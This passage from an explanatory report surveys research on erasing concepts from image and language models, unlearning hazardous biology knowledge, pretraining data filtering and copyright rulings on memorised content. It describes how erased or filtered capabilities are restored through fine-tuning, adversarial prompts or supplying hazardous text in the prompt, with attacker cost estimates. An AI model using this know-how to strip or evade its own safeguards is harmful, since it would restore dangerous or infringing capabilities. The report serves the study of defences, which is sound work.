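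Yuan and colleagues took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that could produce 50 art styles, erased Van Gogh's, and trained the model further on pictures in the other styles. In models erased with ESD, the Van Gogh style returned in 91% to 100% of images, depending on how long the erasure had lasted. For ESD and two other methods, 400 steps of further training were enough to restore the style. An image counted as showing the style if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses. This test was lenient, but no images passed it before the further training.

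Li, Gu and colleagues similarly suggest that an erased model may sit in a small safe region surrounded by weights that produce nudity, so almost any further training moves it out of that region.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to prove something stronger for a simplified, linear diffusion model. A model has to predict noise in every direction, including those that make up the erased concept. If erasure has wiped out its response in those directions, it predicts the noise there badly, and ordinary training pushes it to improve. They put the strength of this push at no less than

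$$2\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)\,\gamma}$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the image and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the directions that fine-tuning changes and those of the concept. They conclude that any overlap at all makes some return inevitable.

The bound doesn't establish that, because the paper defines $\gamma$ by the smallest overlap. If fine-tuning includes even one direction unrelated to the concept, $\gamma$ drops to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The idea may still explain why UCE survives harmless training. UCE changes how the model processes particular names, and training on pictures of other people should have little effect on that.

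### Erasure designed to withstand fine-tuning

An early attempt at a remedy, *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), tries to make relearning damage the model. If someone fine-tunes it on harmful pictures, its ability to draw harmless ones should deteriorate too. ResAlign, the method that Li, Gu and colleagues introduced, instead rehearses the fine-tuning while it erases. It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

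$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]$$

The first term is low when the model is bad at generating harmful images, and $R$ measures how far its other outputs have drifted from the original model's. $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ stands for the weights after simulated fine-tuning, so the bracket penalises any harmful ability that fine-tuning would restore. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

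Working out how each starting weight affects the result of many training steps would take far too much memory. ResAlign therefore treats the fine-tuned weights as the solution to a simpler problem, that of fitting the new pictures while staying close to the starting weights. It also varies the pictures, the training method and the number of steps from one rehearsal to the next, and most of the improvement came from this variety. After harmless training on DreamBench++, a set of pictures for personalising models, NudeNet flagged 22.7% of images from a version without rehearsal and 18.3% from one with a fixed rehearsal. Varying the pictures lowered the rate to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well lowered it to 1.9%.

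The next table compares ResAlign with older methods after 200 steps of harmless training. SafeGen is another method for erasing sexual content, and IMMA was originally designed to stop people personalising a model without permission.

| Method | Before training | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
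| Meta-Unlearning | – | 11.3% | 15.2% |
| IMMA | – | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

ResAlign is the most durable of these methods. Its rate stayed low for up to 500 fine-tuning steps, even though its rehearsals lasted at most 30. Fine-tuning on harmless data still raised the rate from 0.14% to 6.9%. ResAlign can also turn images for harmful or related prompts into distorted mosaics. A version that uses ESD's gentler erasure could avoid this, but its rate was 11.8% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

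Deliberate restoration is harder to resist. When explicit pictures made up a fifth or more of the training data, most of the older methods came close to the original model's rate. ResAlign's rate also rose, but stayed well below that. Li, Gu and colleagues argue that perfect resistance may be impossible, because someone can always teach the model the concept as if it were new.

Yuan and colleagues based another method, DiMUM, on their account of why erasure fails. DiMUM trains the model to produce something specific in place of the erased concept. For the prompt "Van Gogh style", it trains the model on abstract paintings with the same loss as ordinary training, so that the weights can converge to a new solution. During 10,000 further steps of training on other styles, Van Gogh's style returned in at most 17% of images when the erasure had lasted 1,000 steps, and in at most 1% when it had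 lasted 5,000.

Longer erasure also helped some older methods, such as SalUn, whose rate fell from 78% to 9%. But 5,000 steps is a quarter of the training that taught the model its 50 styles, and DiMUM's FID worsened from 40.9 at 2,000 steps to 48.1 at 5,000. In a much smaller model trained on ten classes of tiny images, after DiMUM erased cats, they returned in up to 25% of images, compared with 81% for SalUn.

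These experiments don't justify the word "irreversible" in the paper's title, because the training meant to reverse the erasure never included the erased concept. The results for ResAlign and DiMUM also come from the teams that invented them. Li, Gu and colleagues did retest Meta-Unlearning, but they were comparing it with their own method.

### Open weights and hosted services

The provider of a hosted service decides whether customers can fine-tune its model. If it allows this, it can inspect their training pictures, but that may not be enough. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that companies offering fine-tuning screen the data for harmful content, but that harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. The provider would therefore also need to test each customer's model after training. If the concept has returned, the provider can erase it again, filter the output or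 refuse to run the model.

The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. If the unerased original is also public, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4, anyone who wants the concept can download that model instead of restoring the concept themselves. Erasure can hinder them only if the publisher never released the original, and even then the experiments suggest that a few minutes of training may be enough to restore the concept.

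People can also restore an erased concept by accident. Someone might download a model because the concept has been erased and it is supposed to be safe, train it on harmless pictures and publish the result without knowing that the safeguard is gone. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer must erase a concept permanently or whether responsibility passes to the person who unintentionally restored it. The answer may depend on the law as well as the technique, since the European Union's ban raises the question of what counts as a "significant technical modification".

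## Removing hazardous knowledge from language models, or never training on it

A few minutes of fine-tuning can restore a concept in an erased image model, and unlearned language models have the same weakness. Researchers who study language models have also trained models from scratch without the unwanted subject, to see how quickly a model never trained on it can learn it. Most of the image studies lack this comparison. The subject is usually biology that could help someone make a weapon, or medicine as a harmless substitute. Some of these researchers now propose leaving the subject out of training as the safeguard itself.

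### Scrambling what the model computes

Much of this work uses a test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The experts who wrote the questions asked about related or preliminary knowledge, because questions about actual weapons would help attackers. Guessing scores 25%. A good unlearning method should bring a model close to that score without lowering its score on MMLU, a general exam that covers 57 topics.

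The same project produced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as lists of numbers, the layer's activity. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta^*}(x_r) \rVert^2\right]$$

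Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activity that text $x$ produces in that layer, and $h_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the activity it produced in the original model. The hazardous texts are $x_f$ and the harmless ones are $x_r$. The vector $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far to push the activity along it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the layer's activity is two numbers, a passage about anthrax produces (3, 1), and $c\,u$ is (0, 6). The first term is 3² + 5² = 34, and training lowers it by moving the activity towards (0, 6). The activity for every other hazardous passage moves towards the same point, so the later layers receive less and less information that distinguishes these passages. The second term keeps the activity for harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles, where it was.

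The method's first version, called CUT, calculated a direction instead of picking one at random. It took the difference between the model's activity for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and for "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and did the same for other keywords. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its computer security score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the targets.

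Li, Pan and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by using simple classifiers to try to read the right answers from the model's activity, but the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers also ran an automated search for adversarial prompts on one question from each field. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B, a larger model, in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500.

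Fine-tuning shows that much of the ability remains after unlearning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used RMU to unlearn medicine and then trained the models on medical papers. RMU had raised the models' loss (their error in predicting the next word) on medical text well above that of models trained without medicine, but the loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that a model with a billion parameters needed about 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to recover fully, which is less than a thousandth of 1% of its original training. CUT changes the weights of only three layers, and if RMU's changes are similarly local, fine-tuning may have little to undo.

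*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) deliberately leaves hazardous knowledge in the model, but trains the model to refuse hazardous questions unless a special marker appears at the start of its turn. In a hosted service, only the provider's software can write the marker. This suppression offers little protection for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can add the marker.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

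Would it be enough for a model to behave exactly as if it had never learned a subject? Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with two small models. One had learned English and Korean, and the other, which they call the oracle, had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on text in both languages by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_w p_T(w \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(w \mid x)}{p_S(w \mid x)}\right]$$

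where $p_T(w \mid x)$ is the probability that the teacher, here the oracle, gives to the next token $w$ after the text $x$, and $p_S$ is the student's probability. The sum is zero when the two agree, and training brought it close to zero. The bilingual model now handled Korean as badly as the oracle did.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the bilingual model recovered the language much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and imitated the oracle in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened when the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

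A toy network shows how two models can behave identically but differ in ability. Suppose one part of the network extracts something useful from Korean text, with strength $k$, and a later weight $a$ passes it on, so the effect on the output is $a \times k$. With $k = 5$ and $a = 1$, the effect is 5. Imitation training can reduce it to 0 by setting $a$ to 0. The output is then the same as that of a network where $k$ is 0 because it never learned Korean, so a loss that compares only outputs cannot distinguish the two. But the first network can recover by changing only $a$, and the gradient for $a$ is proportional to $k$, so a larger stored $k$ makes recovery faster. The second network has to learn $k$ from scratch.

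Training a new model to imitate another is called distillation. In practice there is no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The student models saw Korean text during distillation, but the teacher's predictions about it were nearly useless. The students kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones far more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

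The quality of the teacher affects how robust the student is. In the arithmetic test, a teacher unlearned with MaxEnt solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. A teacher unlearned with RMU solved 62% and 6.8%, respectively, and its student was less robust.

Distilling into a completely fresh network costs about as much as training one. To save computation, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and then repairs it by distillation. The damage replaces every weight $\theta$ with

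$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weight to give up and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.218. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and shrinking alone can also work.

Damaging the model more makes the unlearning more robust but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering has to classify all of it.

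Those results come from models with at most 300 million parameters. For WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. They had enough computing power to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of that. UNDO still slowed relearning, but its overall trade-off was no better than that of rival methods. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%, and at $\alpha = 0.6$ it fell to 25%, the same as guessing. Lee and colleagues expect that a company with the original data and more computing power would avoid this damage, which is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and unlearning first would add little to their costs.

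### Leaving the subject out of the training data

Filtering removes text about a hazardous subject from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including text related to biological threats for some models and leaving it out for others.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model compiled the blocklist from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept. The rest go to a small classifier, which predicts whether the text is about the unwanted subject. The whole process uses less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.4%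 of the documents from the main stage of training.

The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions they scored at chance, provided that they had to rate each answer separately and could not compare the options. (Multiple-choice scores can mislead, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right.)

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. They describe the filtered models as resistant throughout, and as more than ten times as durable as models protected after training. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that trains the model so that its activity on hazardous text no longer resembles the original. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but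 did not restore the knowledge filtered models lacked. Filtering therefore protects much better against a concept returning by accident, as often happens in image models.

But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An AI system with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstract, but none of the researchers' defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract in the prompt.

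This weakness can be useful for a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for approved researchers and withhold the database from everyone else.

### How much fine-tuning a filter can withstand

Document filters can miss information in short passages. GPT-2 picked up some French from quotations in English documents, even though its developers had tried to exclude other languages. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens. In their strictest version, they use a classifier to find the medical words in each document and replace them with a blank marker, keeping the rest of the document in the training data.

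They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filtering, and compared their medical ability. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, and both brought scores on two medical exams close to chance.

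Token filtering was also harder to reverse. Fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens to restore the token-filtered model as the RMU model, but only 1.5 times as many to restore the document-filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger advantage for document filtering, perhaps partly because they tested knowledge with exam questions. Rathi and Radford instead measured how well models predict medical papers, and a model can improve at this by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary without learning many facts.

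Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses the documents that a filter removes. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of these documents. The same reversed training did the most to destroy concepts in image models, but DETER applies it during the model's initial training. The table shows the results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns give the rise in loss on the correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text that brought each model back to the unfiltered model's level at predicting medical papers.

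| Method | Medicine | Biology | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Before an attack, RMU appears to remove the most medical knowledge, but it makes that knowledge only slightly harder to recover. Recovery takes 20 times as much text with DETER as with filtering alone, and DETER does less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than RMU or token filtering. In the smallest model, DETER was only three times as durable as filtering, so its advantage appears to grow with model size.

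DETER's lead is smaller on exam questions. By the end of a longer attack, the DETER model's loss on medical questions was level with the token-filtered model's. Two million tokens is still very little text. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, training a model of this size on it takes less than a minute on one H100, a graphics card widely used for AI.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost only about $50 per run. They conclude that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much, but argue that the text is the harder part to get. They think that collecting good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and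 need expert help.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that predict protein sequences. They left viral proteins out of the training data, much as the developers of two open-weight biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had done. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed on others. But the missing sequences are in public databases, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost at most about $80. The cost rose with model size. Filtering therefore gives the most protection when the missing material is hard for an attacker to obtain, as detailed knowledge about weapons may be but pornography is not.

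### Filtering the training data of image models

In the test by Gandikota and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produced about half as many nudity detections as an earlier version. The comparison could not show whether the filter had missed too many nude images or the model could produce nudity without training on them, and the two versions also differed in other ways.

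Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model several times, changing only the share of unsafe images in its training data. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate, weapons and disasters. Each model produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, and a classifier judged the results.

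| Training images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| None that the main classifier flagged | 16.6% |
| None that any of four classifiers flagged | 13.6% |
| None flagged, real web images instead of AI-generated ones | 23.1% |
| None flagged, with a text encoder trained for safety | 9.6% |
| None flagged, then fine-tuned on safe images | 25.3% |

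Filtering unsafe images out of the training data reduced unsafe output with no measurable loss of image quality. For a training run of fixed length, the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, the model produced more unsafe output when they made up 9.6% of its training data than when they made up 1.2%. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of every model's output was unsafe.

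But no filter brought the rate on adversarial prompts near zero. Missed images are unlikely to be the main reason, because only 1% of the images that passed the main classifier were flagged by at least two of the other three. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can probably combine safe parts into unsafe pictures. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe it directly.

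These rates combine several categories of unsafe content, of which nudity is only one. A model can learn to draw a fire or a knife from ordinary images, so some categories would survive any filter. Output of nudity and sexual content followed the share of unsafe training images most closely, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to it. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering a language model's training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can produce without specific knowledge. What a naked body looks like is closer to precise knowledge, so filtering should reduce nudity more than it reduces unsafe output overall.

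The last row of the table shows that adapting a filtered model can make it less safe. Fine-tuning on a small collection of attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had passed as safe, raised the rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no such effect on the filtered language models. Friedrich and colleagues think the training made the model more capable and realistic in general, which also made its unsafe images more recognisable. The filtered model was still safer than the unfiltered ones after the same training.

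Filtering also discards whatever else a model could have learned from the removed images. To avoid this, *Pristine Models* (2026) trains an image model on the whole collection, using a method meant to separate what the model learns from unsafe images into a part to keep and a part that developers can remove. The aim is to combine the safety of filtered training with the image quality of full training.

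### When permitted concepts combine

Some forbidden concepts combine two permitted ones. Leaving every example of the combination out of the training data may not help, because a model can learn the parts from separate images and combine them. Preventing this requires filtering out every image of one of the parts.

Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content, and several large companies have pledged to follow such recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for sexual images of children. They removed pictures of children from the training data and tested whether the model could still produce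 a child wearing glasses.

The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. After filtering, 12 or fewer prompts were enough to produce an image of a child wearing glasses with high probability, although the children looked older. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection, and could bring the concept back even after perfect filtering. The filter also made harmless related images, such as playgrounds, harder to produce. Many adult faces have glasses, so other combinations might be harder for a model to produce.

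Creţu and colleagues also propose a standard for deciding when a defence is strong enough. Let $t_1$ be the time an attacker needs to adapt the model, $t_2$ the time to make and check one image, and $Q$ the number of attempts that makes success likely. The defence is adequate if

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \ge t_{\max}$$

where $t_{\max}$ is a long period that the developer chooses, such as 20 years. Users of a hosted service usually cannot adapt the model, so $t_1$ is zero and the defence has to make $Q$ enormous. With open weights, an attacker can adapt the model first and bring $Q$ down. The defence then has to make adaptation about as hard as training a new model, whereas existing methods of adaptation take less than an hour. By this standard, the researchers found that filtering gave limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones.

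An intimate image of a real person also combines two concepts, nudity and that person's likeness. Removing all people from the training data can stop prompts from producing images of them. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model trained this way, whose developers could not get it to draw anyone. But few customers would want such a model, so a developer would normally have to remove nudity instead. Even then, the model might combine the shape of a body learned from sculpture with the texture of skin learned from ordinary photographs.

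An image editor can produce a nude image of a person without having learned that person's likeness, because the user uploads a photograph that supplies the face, build, pose and surroundings. Similarly, an abstract in the prompt supplied the missing biology to a filtered language model. Filtering the training data can't remove a likeness that the user provides, and most victims of nudification are not famous enough for a model to have learned their faces anyway. Filtering could still make an editor worse at drawing the naked body, but how much worse is unclear because the image experiments described here all used text-to-image models.

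## Copyright rulings on characters and song lyrics

Courts have ordered AI providers to stop producing particular characters and song lyrics. Most of these disputes concerned what users receive, but a Munich court also prohibited OpenAI from keeping certain lyrics in its models. A provider can perhaps obey an order about outputs by adding a filter. Obeying an order about a model's weights is much harder, as is proving compliance.

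### Ultraman and the keyword filter

On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the company behind Tab, a Chinese website where users could chat with an AI and ask it for pictures. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, explain that prompts containing "Ultraman" produced pictures of the Japanese superhero. The court found that the company had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character. It awarded the licence holder 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), according to The Fashion Law's *Chinese Court Takes on First Copyright Case Against Generative AI Platform*.

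By the time of the trial, the company had started to block certain keywords, but Wolters Kluwer's *Awaken, the warrior of light* reports that the claimant could still produce similar pictures with related keywords. The court therefore ordered the company to do more. According to HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies*, the court required enough protection that users' ordinary prompts related to Ultraman would no longer produce infringing pictures.

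This resembles the plain-word test for erased models, and it probably doesn't cover adversarial prompts. A keyword filter can still fail such a test if it misses a synonym. A filter that checks the finished picture would catch Ultraman whatever the prompt, but it would need a threshold for how close a resemblance is too close. The NYS Science & Technology Law Center notes that the ruling leaves a difficult question about how much filtering a court can demand.

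The claimant also wanted the company to delete the Ultraman material from its training data. The court refused because another company had trained the model, according to The Fashion Law, or because the images came from an outside supplier, according to Wolters Kluwer. Deleting the images alone would not have removed the trained model's ability to draw Ultraman.

Article 14 of China's rules on generative AI requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and correct the problem with measures such as further training of the model, according to HFG. Tab's operator was using someone else's model, so filtering was more realistic than further training. In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held another platform liable for helping users generate Ultraman images, according to Hogan Lovells.

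### Song lyrics inside OpenAI's models

GEMA, a German music rights society, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Landgericht (LG) München I, a regional court in Munich, decided the case on 11 November 2025. The full judgment is *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025).

GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the words of each song, its chorus or its first verse, with web search turned off. The answers contained recognisable lyrics, often mixed with invented lines. OpenAI didn't dispute that the lyrics had been in its training data, but it argued that the lawyers had provoked the answers. To show how a prompt can do this, it wrote a riddle with 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying 6 by 6. Together, the solutions formed lines from two of the songs.

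The court thought the riddle supported GEMA. OpenAI had needed a long series of instructions to assemble a few lines, while GEMA's questions supplied little more than a title, so the lyrics GEMA obtained must have come from the model. Researchers who probe an image model for an erased concept must likewise work out how much of the picture their probe supplied.

The court also ruled out chance, given the length and complexity of the lyrics. One of the passages it examined, the chorus of "36 Grad", has 25 words. Suppose a model that had never seen the song gave each correct next word a probability of 1 in 10. It would produce the whole chorus once in $10^{25}$ attempts. A model that had memorised the song and gave each word a probability of 99% would succeed 78% of the time. The judgment mentions perplexity as another way to detect memorisation. For a passage of $n$ words it is

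$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after the ones before it. (Real models use tokens, which can be parts of words.) The perplexity is 10 for the first model and 1.01 for the second. A very low value for a long and unusual passage suggests that the model has memorised it.

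### When memorised text counts as a copy

German law treats a work as copied if someone has fixed it in a physical form from which people can perceive it, directly or with a device. OpenAI objected that nobody could point to a record in its models that held a particular song, but LG München I ruled that identifying such a record was unnecessary. An MP3 file is a copy even though it compresses the music, and so is a JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture throughout the file. The court did not decide how memorisation works in detail, because it was enough that the model could reproduce the lyrics recognisably.

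The court held that a copy exists even if making it perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, though the work may then not be available to the public. The judgment cites one legal commentary that disagrees. If higher courts accept the court's view, a provider can't comply through unlearning that merely makes the lyrics hard to reach.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in European copyright law that lets companies copy works in order to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, and that a model may absorb information such as grammar and word use, but it did not extend the exception to memorised lyrics. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

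### What the Munich court ordered

The order prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its language models and, separately, from reproducing them or making them available in its chatbot's answers. Both prohibitions cover parts of the lyrics, and the one on answers also covers altered versions. Each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them.

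The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models. Users had asked simple, open questions that did not dictate the content. The court accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output, so adversarial prompts might lead to a different result.

OpenAI asked for at least six months to comply, but the court granted no grace period. OpenAI had said that training a new model takes six months, and GEMA had sent a warning letter on 6 November 2024, more than a year before the judgment. The court reasoned that OpenAI could have trained a new model in that time or bought a licence.

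OpenAI argued that current research offers no way to unlearn particular content. In its summary of the facts, the court accepted a similar point, that researchers have found no complete way to prevent such outputs for every possible prompt, but it still issued the order. Its reasoning about the deadline suggests that if unlearning doesn't work, the provider should retrain the model or pay for the lyrics.

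OpenAI has appealed. It says the court misunderstood the technology and that its models learn statistical patterns and don't store copies that users can simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reported no final decision as of the end of July 2026. A case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

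On 31 July 2026, the same judges applied their reasoning to music, ruling largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, whose AI generates songs. According to the court's summary, reproduced in DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. From these prompts, Suno generated recognisable versions of six well-known pieces. The court found that Suno's models contained the music and that Suno was responsible for the outputs. It also held that merely offering the model and app infringed copyright. This ruling isn't final either.

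### The English ruling on Stable Diffusion

A week before the Munich ruling on lyrics, the English High Court decided a case about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI, for training on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about copying in training because it could not show that any copying had happened in the United Kingdom.

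Getty also dropped its copyright claim about outputs, saying it no longer needed an injunction because Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports this explanation and doubts that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory. The judge therefore never had to decide whether the blocks were adequate. In the Guangzhou case, a filter failed when the claimant tested it.

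The remaining claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK. The judge accepted that offering the weights for download there counted as importing them, as Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. But she held that the weights "are not themselves an infringing copy and they do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

The English and German rulings contradict each other less than they appear to. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's pictures. It did not claim that the model stored them, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI Getty granted permission to appeal*. In the German case, GEMA showed that the model reproduced lyrics from nine songs nearly word for word. Both courts accept that a model can learn patterns from a work without containing the work. An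 English court might still find a copy in a model that can reproduce lyrics this closely.

Getty has appealed on whether a model has to store an actual copy to be an infringing copy. Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026 with Getty appeal* reports that the judge gave permission because reasonable lawyers could disagree about that question and the appeal had a real prospect of success. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

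A victory for Getty could make unlearning irrelevant to this kind of claim. If a model infringes copyright because of how it was made, removing a picture from the finished weights doesn't change how it was made. The provider would need a licence, or a new model trained without the pictures.

### Duties about outputs and duties about weights

| Case | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraman, Guangzhou, February 2024 | Ordinary related prompts must not produce infringing pictures | No order to delete training data |
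| Getty Images v Stability AI, London, November 2025 | Getty dropped the claim after Stability agreed to block prompts | The weights are not an infringing copy |
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | The chatbot must not output the lyrics, even in part or altered | The models must not contain the lyrics |
| GEMA v Suno, Munich, July 2026 | Suno is responsible for the outputs | The memorised music is a copy |

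If the duty concerns outputs, suppression can be enough, at least for a hosted service. Lyrics are easier to filter than characters because they are fixed texts. A program could split each song into overlapping sequences of five words and look for them in the chatbot's answers. The 25-word chorus has 21 such sequences, and if the model changes one word in the middle, 16 of them still match. The filter would miss a translation, and if it required only a few matches, it would also block lawful quotations. The provider of an open-weight model like Stable Diffusion cannot control whether users run a filter.

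If the duty applies to the weights, the same filter does not fulfil it, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Many unlearning methods may not be enough either, since a method that only makes the lyrics harder to retrieve would not satisfy the Munich court. Experiments have shown that ESD, UCE and RMU all leave much of a concept recoverable, but not how well these methods would remove the exact text of a song.

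Retraining is the most dependable remedy, and it may not require leaving the songs out. Researchers suspect that models memorise a text mainly because it appears many times in the training data. GEMA suggested that OpenAI could train on the data after effectively removing duplicates. If the new model learned something from a song but could not reproduce it, its weights would not count as a copy under the court's reasoning.

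A provider may also be able to comply without changing the model. The case tracker describes the order as a ban on reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, where OpenAI had some of its servers. A provider might move the model abroad and filter what German users see. But other European Union countries apply the same copyright directive, and their courts could reach the same conclusion about the weights.

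### Could unlearning prove that the lyrics are gone?

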